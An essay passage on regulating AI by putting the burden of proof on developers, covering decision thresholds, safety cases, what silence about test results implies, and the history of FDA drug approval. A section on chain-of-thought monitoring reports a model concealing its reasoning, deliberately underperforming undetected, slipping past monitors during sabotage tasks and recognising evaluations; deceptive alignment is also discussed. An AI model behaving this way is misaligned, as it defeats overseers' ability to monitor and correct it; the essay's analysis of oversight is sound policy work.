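If a wrongful licence does 100 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the threshold is about 1%, and the regulator should refuse. If it does only 10 times as much, the threshold is 9.1%, and the regulator should license the same system on the same evidence. The decision changes at a ratio of about 43. Two regulators could therefore agree about every test result and still reach opposite decisions because one of them thinks an accident would be worse.

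Test results can still change the decision. Before the test, the chance that a system is unsafe is 10%, so the regulator should refuse a licence whether the ratio is 10 or 100. At a ratio of 10, a developer whose system passes the test but who keeps the result secret loses a licence it could have had. If a second test were equally accurate and independent of the first, only about 0.5% of the systems that passed both would be unsafe, and the regulator could license them even at a ratio of 100. But if the second test misses the same flaws as the first, passing it adds almost no evidence of safety.

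The result also depends on the starting figure of 90%, which is the hardest one to defend for a new kind of technology. If only half of the systems were safe to begin with, 17.4% of those that passed the first test would be unsafe, and the regulator should refuse at both ratios.

How much harm each mistake does depends partly on how the state designs the licence. A wrongful refusal does less harm if the developer can return in three months with better evidence, so the ratio goes up. The ratio comes down if officials can withdraw a licence before an unsafe system does much damage, because a wrongful licence then does less harm. If someone regards a catastrophe as infinitely bad, the threshold is zero and no test is good enough. Sunstein's objection then applies again, because refusing may also carry some tiny chance of catastrophe.

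### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer can combine test results with other reasons for thinking that a system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an early and detailed account of how this might work for AI. It explains that regulators of energy, petrochemicals and transport traditionally checked whether firms had followed specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this did not encourage firms to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. A safety case places the burden of persuasion on the developer, because the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe unless the developer's argument is convincing.

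A safety case has four parts, which Buhl and colleagues illustrate with an imaginary AI model.

- The *objective* is what the developer has to show, in this example that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 1 in 10 million.
- The *scope* is the conditions under which the case holds. Anyone with a free account can use the model, and the case allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt it and what tools they attach to it. After that, the developer needs a new case.
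- The *argument* is that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried.
- The *evidence* includes tests for dangerous capabilities, experts' views on where the danger lines are, and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave.

Confirming that objective directly would take 30 million years of operation without a disaster, by the rule of three. The safety case therefore depends almost entirely on its argument, especially on whether the tests cover every route to a disaster. Buhl and colleagues offer their example only as a sketch and do not claim that such a case would be good enough.

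One criticism of safety cases is that they can give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write or review. Most practitioners consider them effective, but there is little empirical evidence that they work. They are easier than fixed rules to adapt to a fast-changing technology, and they put the work on the party that knows most. But they depend on the reviewer's judgement, which may be inconsistent or too friendly to the industry. They may also be long, technical and partly confidential, and a confidential safety case could satisfy a regulator without informing the people exposed to the risk.

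Methods for making safety cases for AI are still developing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate "nascent" and re-examines the foundations of the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed. Its case study covers weapons of mass destruction and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training or testing while pursuing other aims. Deceptive alignment is a severe test for a safety case because a deceptive model would also show good behaviour.

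Buhl and colleagues mainly discussed the decision to release a model. By September 2026, OpenAI was applying the idea to training as well. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

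A weak point is that the people judging these safety cases work for the company that wants the run to go ahead. OpenAI proposed that several senior managers review each case and that any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, which would give them a reason to take it seriously. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the guidelines would be enough but thought carrying them out fully would be a large improvement on existing practice.

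In November 2026 OpenAI went further and proposed industry-wide limits on AI capabilities. Developers would demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. But the company left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as one measure of progress. InfoCom noted that the figures OpenAI published came from its own internal code, so outsiders could not verify them. A regulator that had to rely on such figures could not independently check how close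 a developer was to a limit.

### Is the burden a ban?

Opponents of putting the burden of proof on AI developers argue that nobody knows what a proof of a model's safety would look like. They say that requiring developers to prove safety beyond reasonable doubt would in effect ban all AI development. Some also worry that strict rules would hold back careful developers and let a reckless one get ahead.

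Supporters reply that the evidence they are asking for need not be a mathematical proof. A developer could submit test results and arguments about how it trained the model, and a government body could review them. Supporters also object to the alternative, in which a model counts as safe until an outside team finds something wrong with it, because a small team with limited time and access may find nothing wrong with a dangerous model.

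Both sides are partly right, because the difficulty of meeting the burden depends on the model. The developer of a weak model can argue that it is incapable of causing a catastrophe, and testing can support that claim fairly well. Once a model is too capable for that argument, the developer has to show that the safeguards will hold or that the model will not use its dangerous abilities, and Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. The burden is therefore light for most AI systems and closest to a ban for the most dangerous ones, which is roughly where its supporters want it to be heavy.

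OpenAI's conduct gives some evidence of how this works in practice. In August 2026, it had preliminary signs that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack capability in its safety rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that it kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. Some Astra work met the new security standards, while much of the rest waited for upgrades. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's requirements slow the release of models. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, insisted that pacing does not mean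 stopping.

So a burden of this kind can delay development without ending it. But OpenAI chose the standard and decided when it had met it. A regulator that gave more weight to the harm from a wrongful licence might refuse on the same evidence.

A safety standard that no developer can meet amounts to a ban until one can. The prohibition proposed in *Taking control* could easily have that effect. OpenAI accepts a similar condition for one kind of work, fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems would build better AI systems without human direction. In a statement quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, it says developers should not pursue this "unless and until it can be done safely".

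## What can be inferred from a failure to disclose

Under premise 3, a developer that refuses to disclose how its technology works, or cannot explain it, has not shown that the risk is acceptable. If the developer is withholding its test results, this is almost true by definition, since evidence cannot persuade people who have not seen it. Many people also infer that a silent developer must be hiding bad results, because it would have published good ones. How far the state may intervene depends partly on whether they are right. A missing safety case may be enough to justify delaying a licence, but the state needs some evidence that a developer is dangerous before treating it as such.

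### Why silence can be bad news

The stronger conclusion comes from two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. Their argument, which economists call unravelling, assumes that a firm knows how good its product is, can disclose this for free, and cannot get away with lying about it.

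Suppose five firms sell products of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and buyers pay $1 for each point of quality they expect. If every firm stays silent, buyers expect the average and pay $3. Firm 5 can get $5 by disclosing, so it does. Buyers then expect an average of 2.5 from the other four, so firm 4 discloses too. The average of the remaining firms falls to 2, which makes firm 3 disclose, and then to 1.5, which makes firm 2 disclose. Only firm 1 has nothing to gain, and buyers correctly take its silence as a sign that it is the worst.

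The result changes if disclosure costs something. Suppose it costs each firm $1.25, perhaps for an outside laboratory. Firm 5 still discloses, because it keeps $3.75 instead of $3. Firm 4 also discloses, because it keeps $2.75 instead of the $2.50 it would get by staying silent with firms 1 to 3. But firm 3 would keep only $1.75 by disclosing, and buyers will pay $2 for a product from one of the three silent firms. Its product is decent, but proving that would cost more than it would bring in. Firms 1 to 3 therefore all stay silent, and buyers can infer from silence an average quality of 2, not the worst quality.

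*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), by the accounting scholar Ronald Dye, considers firms that may have nothing to disclose. For example, there might be ten firms, two at each quality level from 1 to 5. One firm in each pair has tested its product, the other has not, and no firm can prove that it has no results. Even if disclosure is free, the tested firms of quality 1 and 2 can stay silent and pass as untested. Buyers then face seven silent firms, only two of which are concealing results. They expect an average quality of about 2.6 from these seven, so even the tested firm of quality 2 does better by staying silent.

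A state can remove this hiding place by making every firm run the test, but only if a suitable test exists.

The argument also assumes that people draw the right conclusion from silence, and often they don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a laboratory game. One player saw a secret number and chose whether to reveal it to another, who then had to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second when it was accurate. Players revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, as the theory predicts, but many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

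Film-goers also seem to infer too little from silence. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) found that films which studios hid from critics before release took 10 to 30% more at the US box office than otherwise similar films. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, suggests that policymakers should help customers interpret silence. Regulators can learn to be more suspicious than film-goers. But if customers don't treat silence as a bad sign, developers have less reason to disclose, and a state that relies on voluntary disclosure will get too little of it.

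### Adverse inference in court

Courts have drawn conclusions from missing evidence for centuries. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and gave back the empty setting. When the goldsmith did not produce the stones at trial, the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality unless he produced them, and to set damages accordingly.

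An adverse inference is a conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. Courts usually draw one only if the party controlled the evidence, the evidence bears on the dispute, and the party has no good explanation for its absence. They are more careful when the party has lost the evidence. Under a US federal rule amended in 2015, a judge must find that a party intended to deprive its opponent of lost electronic records before telling jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable to that party.

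An adverse inference is also limited to what the withheld evidence would have shown. The goldsmith's failure to produce the stones settled how much they were worth, but the boy still had to prove that the goldsmith's shop had taken them. If an AI developer refuses to disclose its tests for cyberattack capability, a regulator might reasonably presume that the tests found a dangerous level of that capability. It would have much less reason to presume that the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

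### DuPont and Iraq

DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) alleged that by 1981 DuPont had evidence that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus, and that the company later found the chemical in local drinking water. American law requires companies to report information that suggests a substantial risk to health, and the EPA said DuPont had failed to do so. Much of the evidence came out only because a farmer near the plant sued over his dying cattle and his lawyer sent the company's documents to the EPA in 2001.

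In 2005 DuPont agreed, without admitting liability, to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The penalty was the largest of its kind that the agency had ever obtained, but DuPont's sales that year exceeded $25 billion. In 2012, three epidemiologists chosen by both sides of a related lawsuit reported probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. A regulator who in the 1980s had inferred bad news from the company's silence would have been right.

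The DuPont case alone cannot show how reliably one can infer harm from a failure to disclose. DuPont's files became famous because they concerned a harmful chemical. If another company hid reassuring results, hardly anyone would sue over them or write a book about them.

Iraq shows how the inference can fail. In November 2002, United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441 required Iraq to give a full account of its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq's declaration of about 12,000 pages left major questions open, including what had happened to its anthrax and nerve agent. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, criticised Iraq's cooperation in January 2003. In February he warned the Council not to conclude that unaccounted-for weapons existed, although he could not rule it out. In March he reported more cooperation and said the remaining work would take months, but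 the United States and its allies invaded later that month.

The US-led Iraq Survey Group found no weapons stockpiles and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had done much of this without international supervision or adequate records, so in 2003 it had no easy way to prove the weapons were gone. Saddam Hussein had also wanted Iran to think he might still have them.

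Iraq had not met its burden of proving that it had no weapons of mass destruction, and that failure justified more inspections. Its earlier deceptions also made suspicion reasonable. But the case for invasion depended on the weapons existing, and Iraq's failure to prove their absence did not show that it had them.

### Good reasons for secrecy

A failure to disclose is stronger evidence that a system is unsafe when developers of safe systems rarely withhold their test results. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 developers have unsafe systems, and that 90 of those 100 withhold their results.

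| Safe developers that withhold results | Silent and safe | Silent and unsafe | Chance that a silent developer is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 720 | 90 | 11% |
| 30% | 270 | 90 | 25% |
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 67% |

How much can be inferred from a developer's failure to disclose its results depends on how many safe developers also withhold theirs. If four-fifths of safe developers do, silence barely changes the original 10% estimate of the chance that a developer is unsafe. If only a twentieth do, most silent developers are unsafe.

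Safe developers can have good reasons to stay silent. Some information would help an attacker, such as the guard rota at a nuclear plant or exactly how an AI company monitors its models for misuse. Some is commercially valuable, and a company that spent years finding a better training method will not want to give it to its competitors. Some knowledge is dangerous to publish even if the publisher is careful. In 2011 a US government advisory board asked two scientific journals to leave out details of how researchers had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The board changed its mind a few months later, after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in 2012.

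These are reasons against disclosing information publicly, but a developer can usually give the same information to a regulator in confidence, as drug companies do with their manufacturing methods. Silence is more informative once such a confidential channel exists, because few safe developers have a good reason to refuse to use it. The situation then moves towards the bottom row of the table.

Confidential disclosure has drawbacks. A regulator that collects every developer's secrets is an attractive target for hackers. In 2015 the US government announced that hackers had stolen its background-check records on 21.5 million people. A developer that doubts the regulator's security might therefore refuse in good faith, although it could still let officials read the files on its own premises. The public must also trust a regulator whose evidence it cannot see, and a state that compels access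 has to respect the privacy of the firm and its users.

### What AI developers disclose

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored companies that make large AI models on 100 indicators of transparency. The latest edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), covers 13 companies and gives an average score of 41, 17 points lower than the year before. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), puts the average at 40. Scores may have fallen partly because the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them stricter.

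IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* attributes the pattern mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, and finds little sign of an industry-wide incentive. If unravelling worked well here, IBM's disclosures would put pressure on the others to follow. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses are a partial exception. They scored about five times as high as the rest on how they build their models, including the data and computing power they use. Business customers may ask more questions and be more suspicious when they don't get answers.

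The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also grades companies on information sharing, using a panel of seven experts that includes Russell. In July 2026 Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and Meta a D+. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI each got a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral a D-. The three companies with the best sharing grades also had the three best overall safety grades. This is weak evidence that companies that disclose less are more dangerous, because the sharing grade counts towards the overall one and experts cannot give a company credit for precautions they have never heard of.

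Other evidence suggests that more open developers do not always have safer models. On Stanford's index, the five companies that publish their models' weights were more transparent on average than the eight that do not. But Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that models with published weights did worst in an independent group's comparison of the risks that leading models pose as autonomous agents.

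Gaps in disclosure matter even if they do not show that a model is dangerous. Kierans and colleagues point out that these gaps leave the checking of safety claims largely to the companies and to evaluators working under contract. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, which cover matters such as fairness and privacy.

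### When there is nothing to disclose

A developer could publish all its files and still be unable to explain its model. Interpretability researchers try to explain models by tracing the calculations inside them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. But when they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

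A less demanding method is to read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. A monitor, often another AI, can search that text for signs that the model plans to cheat or cause damage. This works only if the text reflects what the model is doing. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

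In September 2026 OpenAI reported that reading a model's chain of thought had become a weaker way to monitor it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to check a model's alignment besides reading its reasoning.

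These tests showed what Astra could do when instructed, and OpenAI found no evidence that it was hiding reasoning inside ordinary text. OpenAI also described Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flags depend partly on reading the chain of thought, fewer flags could also mean that Astra conceals more.

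The trend seems to have continued. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. He expects this kind of monitoring to have little value soon in the cases that matter most, though he thinks monitors that read both the reasoning and the actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape. At Astra's launch, Pachocki said that as models become more capable, "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder" (CNA, *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*).

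Better interpretability would not be enough without a way to act on what it reveals. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute questioned both interpretability and chain-of-thought monitoring, arguing that "detection is not prevention".

### Does blameless ignorance justify the same measures?

People who live near a tank of toxic gas are in the same danger whether its owner is hiding the test results or cannot tell why the valves stick. The owner's innocence is therefore a weak objection to a measure meant to protect the neighbours, such as keeping the tank empty until somebody knows more. Even blameless ignorance can justify inspection, a licence requirement or a suspension, provided the possible harm is grave enough.

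But premise 3 is too strong, because a developer can sometimes show that a technology is safe without being able to explain how it works. Regulators approve some medicines whose mechanism nobody knows, based on trials in patients. The premise should therefore apply only to a developer that cannot explain its technology and also has no other good evidence that the risk is acceptable. If the state demanded an explanation regardless, a firm that had been hiding its files could end a suspension by disclosing them, while an honest firm that doesn't understand its technology might wait for decades.

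This correction does little to help the developers of the most capable AI models. Tests seem to be getting less reliable as models get better at recognising them. Chain-of-thought monitoring also seems to be getting less reliable, and interpretability is not yet good enough to replace either.

A developer can also be to blame for not knowing about a hazard. Kierans and colleagues cite Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japan's system for governing nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of "uncomfortable knowledge". As a result, serious safety problems persisted even though everyone followed the formal procedures. An AI developer might similarly avoid a test because it fears the result.

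A developer might also choose a design that is harder to understand. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass calculations through the same layers repeatedly and can do more of their work without writing anything down. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable. A developer that picks such a design for its speed or cost cannot fairly present the resulting opacity as bad luck.

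Concealment justifies some measures that ignorance does not. A state can fine a company for hiding results it had a duty to report, but fining it for not knowing what nobody knows would be pointless and unfair. Concealment also makes a developer's other evidence less believable. A regulator relies on the developer for most of the evidence in a safety case, so once it catches a developer hiding one bad result, it has reason to repeat the other tests or have an outsider repeat them.

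There is also a practical reason to distinguish admitted ignorance from concealment. OpenAI itself published the unfavourable findings about Astra's monitorability. If admitting ignorance brought the same penalties as concealment, the next developer with a similar result would have little reason to report it.

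## Licensing a product: medicines and chemicals

In September 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a raspberry-flavoured liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that doctors already prescribed safely as tablets and powder for streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist had found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol. A company laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it for toxicity. Diethylene glycol is a poison, and the medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats.

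Selling a toxic drug was bad for business but legal, as Ballentine (1981) explains in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. It could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it had none. If the label had said "solution", the FDA would have had no legal grounds to seize it. The company's owner said he could not have foreseen the deaths and was not responsible for them. But a few simple animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger.

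### From seizing drugs to approving them

The 1906 drug law put the burden of proof on the government. According to Meadows (2006), in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, officials had to show that a drug's label was false and misleading before they could take the drug off the market. A 1912 amendment covered false claims of a cure, but only if the seller intended to defraud buyers. A former shirt salesman from Pittsburgh sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. The government took him to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken the extract, but the jury sided with him.

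After the sulfanilamide deaths, Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which made manufacturers submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But the application took effect automatically unless the FDA rejected it within a fixed period, initially 60 days. The manufacturer therefore had the burden of production, while the FDA still had to find grounds for refusal by the deadline. Seidman's *Protection or Overprotection in Drug Regulation?* adds that the FDA could not demand evidence that a drug worked, and that in practice nobody supervised tests on people.

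Thalidomide exposed both weaknesses. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* reports that an American firm applied in 1960 to sell this sedative, which Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, thought the tests inadequate and kept asking for more information, which restarted the review period each time. Meanwhile, doctors abroad began to see babies born with missing or shortened limbs. The drug caused more than ten thousand birth defects worldwide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

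Kelsey kept thalidomide off sale in the United States, but about 20,000 Americans took it. Its distributor had given 1,200 doctors more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets, and the doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Seidman reports that 624 of the patients were pregnant and ten women who took tablets from American sources early in pregnancy had babies with deformities.

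The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 replaced approval by default with a requirement that the FDA expressly approve a drug before it can be sold, so the manufacturer now carries the burden of persuasion as well. The amendments also required patients' consent to trials, gave the FDA control over human testing, and made manufacturers prove through well-controlled studies that their drugs worked. Proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Senator Kefauver had been campaigning against overpriced and useless drugs before the thalidomide scandal, which gave him the votes to pass the amendments.

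The amount of evidence grew quickly. Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938 and 430 pages for one in 1958. Its application for an anaesthetic in 1968 ran to about 72,000 pages in 167 volumes.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a company finds a compound that lowers blood pressure in rats. After further laboratory and animal tests, it sends the FDA the results and a plan for testing the compound on people. It may begin these human tests 30 days later without explicit approval, unless the FDA objects. The company also needs the consent of an institutional review board, a panel of scientists and non-scientists that protects the participants.

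Human trials then proceed in three phases, each exposing more people than the last. The final two columns below come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), by the trade association BIO and two data firms.

| Stage | Who takes part | Main question | Share that continue | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20 to 100 people, usually healthy | What dose can people tolerate? | 52% | 2.3 years |
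| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? | 29% | 3.6 years |
| Phase III | Usually 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it do better than a dummy pill or an existing treatment? | 58% | 3.3 years |
| Review | Officials and outside advisers | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 91% | 1.3 years |

Of 1,000 compounds that enter Phase I trials, about 79 reach the market, after an average of 10.5 years. The regulator's review takes only about an eighth of that time. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) notes that the main burden of approval regulation is the experiments that come before the decision.

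Estimates of the total cost vary widely. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) put the median at $985 million per approved drug, including the cost of failures and of tying up capital for years. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) had earlier estimated about $2.6 billion, using confidential data from drug companies.

If the blood-pressure drug succeeds in Phase III, the company submits its trial results and manufacturing data to the FDA and pays a fee of more than $4 million. FDA reviewers then decide whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use, rather than whether it is safe in the ordinary sense. In 1964 the FDA's commissioner told Congress that applying the dictionary definition of safety would have taken insulin off the market.

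The label then sets out the approved use, the dose and the warnings. The company may advertise the drug only for that use, although doctors may prescribe it for others. An FDA lawyer told Seidman in the 1970s that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia. The FDA later approved it, in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, with strict controls to prevent pregnant women from taking it. The drug was just as hazardous as before, but the FDA judged the risk acceptable for those patients under those controls.

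Trials cannot find every danger. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a side effect, its true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. A side effect that affects 1 patient in 10,000 has about a 26% chance of appearing in a trial that size, yet it would harm about 100 people if a million took the drug. The FDA therefore collects reports of harm from doctors, patients and companies after approval. It can change the label, order more studies or withdraw the drug, and in an emergency the health secretary can suspend an approval at once.

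This last stage has been the weakest. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. A company has a strong reason to finish the trials it needs to start selling a drug, but much less reason to finish a later trial that might end its sales.

The FDA has also been trying to speed up its review. In June 2025 it announced that it would give selected companies vouchers for a decision within one or two months. The vouchers shorten the review but not the roughly nine years of trials before it.

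### Approval without an explanation

None of these steps requires the company to explain how its drug works. If nobody knows the mechanism, FDA rules require the label to include that fact. The label for levetiracetam, a widely used epilepsy drug, states that its precise mechanism is unknown. Doctors gave lithium for mania for decades, and people accepted general anaesthetics for more than a century, without knowing how either worked.

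Regulators accept this ignorance because a trial can show what a drug does to patients without showing why. There can also be a convincing explanation of why a drug should help patients when it actually harms them. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning of sudden death in such patients. But in a trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

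If the regulator had licensed only drugs whose mechanism was known, patients would have lost useful drugs. A good explanation of how encainide worked would not have saved the people it killed.

Trial data ordinarily make up for not knowing how a treatment works, but knowing how it works still has some value as evidence, especially when there is little else. In November 2025 the FDA's leaders announced a "plausible mechanism" pathway for diseases so rare that a normal trial is impossible. A company may rely on results from a few patients if it can identify the biological cause of the disease and show that its treatment acts on that cause, which makes up for some of the missing trial data.

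Drug regulation has also increased knowledge about drugs. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who wrote that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to research them. AI Now thinks regulation might do something similar for AI. It might, but the law mostly made companies produce evidence of drugs' effects, and such evidence can accumulate for decades without anyone finding the mechanism, as it has for lithium.

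### Is the regulator too cautious?

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case that the 1962 amendments did more harm than good. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), he found that the average number of new chemical entities (drugs based on a molecule not sold before) that companies introduced fell from 41.5 a year between 1951 and 1962 to 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970.

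To estimate how many new drugs would have been introduced without the amendments, he built a model in which the number depended on prescription sales, spending on doctors, and how many drugs companies had already introduced. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962 and projected it forward, which gave about 41 new drugs a year. He blamed the amendments for the whole shortfall of about 25 a year.

Peltzman considered whether the missing new drugs would have been useless, in which case losing them did no harm. He reasoned that if doctors had been wasting money on useless new drugs, demand would fall as they found out. He found little difference between demand for new drugs shortly after their introduction and demand four years later. According to Seidman, Peltzman estimated that the amendments saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300 million to $400 million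 in lost drugs and information and another $50 million in reduced competition. Peltzman likened the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10% on drug purchases.

Peltzman's model used only 15 years of data, and new drug introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. He replied that his model accounted for that earlier fall. He also pointed to Britain, which had no such amendments. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. This comparison suggests that the amendments had a large effect, though somewhat smaller than his model implies.

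Peltzman's measure of waste is less convincing because it assumes that doctors discover within four years which drugs don't work. But by Seidman's own description of the drug market, doctors cannot learn much from experience without large controlled experiments, and they rely heavily on what manufacturers say. After the 1962 amendments took effect, the FDA reviewed the effectiveness of drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, and doctors had been prescribing many of them for years. The amendments probably saved patients from much more waste than Peltzman estimated.

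Counting new drugs also gives a breakthrough and a minor variant equal weight. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, told Congress in 1974 that the number of important new drugs had stayed fairly steady. But deciding which drugs are important takes judgement, and the FDA was not neutral.

Other critics looked at delay. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs available in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971 and found that American patients often waited longer. But waiting sometimes protected them. Britain allowed the heart drug practolol in 1970, and the manufacturer withdrew the tablets in 1975 after they damaged patients' eyes and abdomens.

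The best evidence that the FDA had been too slow comes from a change in 1992, when Congress let it charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even on extreme assumptions, patients lost about 56,000 years of life to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. However, the fees came with review deadlines, and Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed their data. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerating the approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

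Approved drugs often turn out to be riskier than regulators thought. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later got a serious new warning or were withdrawn for safety reasons, though companies withdrew only three. Around 20 million Americans had taken Vioxx, a painkiller approved in 1999, before its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

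For serious diseases, the FDA often accepts weaker evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, on condition that the company later proves the drug helps patients. This makes sense if refusing a good drug would lead to deaths. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) found that of 46 such approvals of cancer drugs with more than five years of follow-up, only 20 had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, was on the market from 2011 to 2023, although a large trial had found no benefit by 2019.

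It is hard to say whether the FDA is too strict overall. Hiring more reviewers seems to have been a clear improvement, since it shortened the wait without lowering the standard of proof. Lowering the standard also gets drugs to patients sooner, but some of those drugs don't work.

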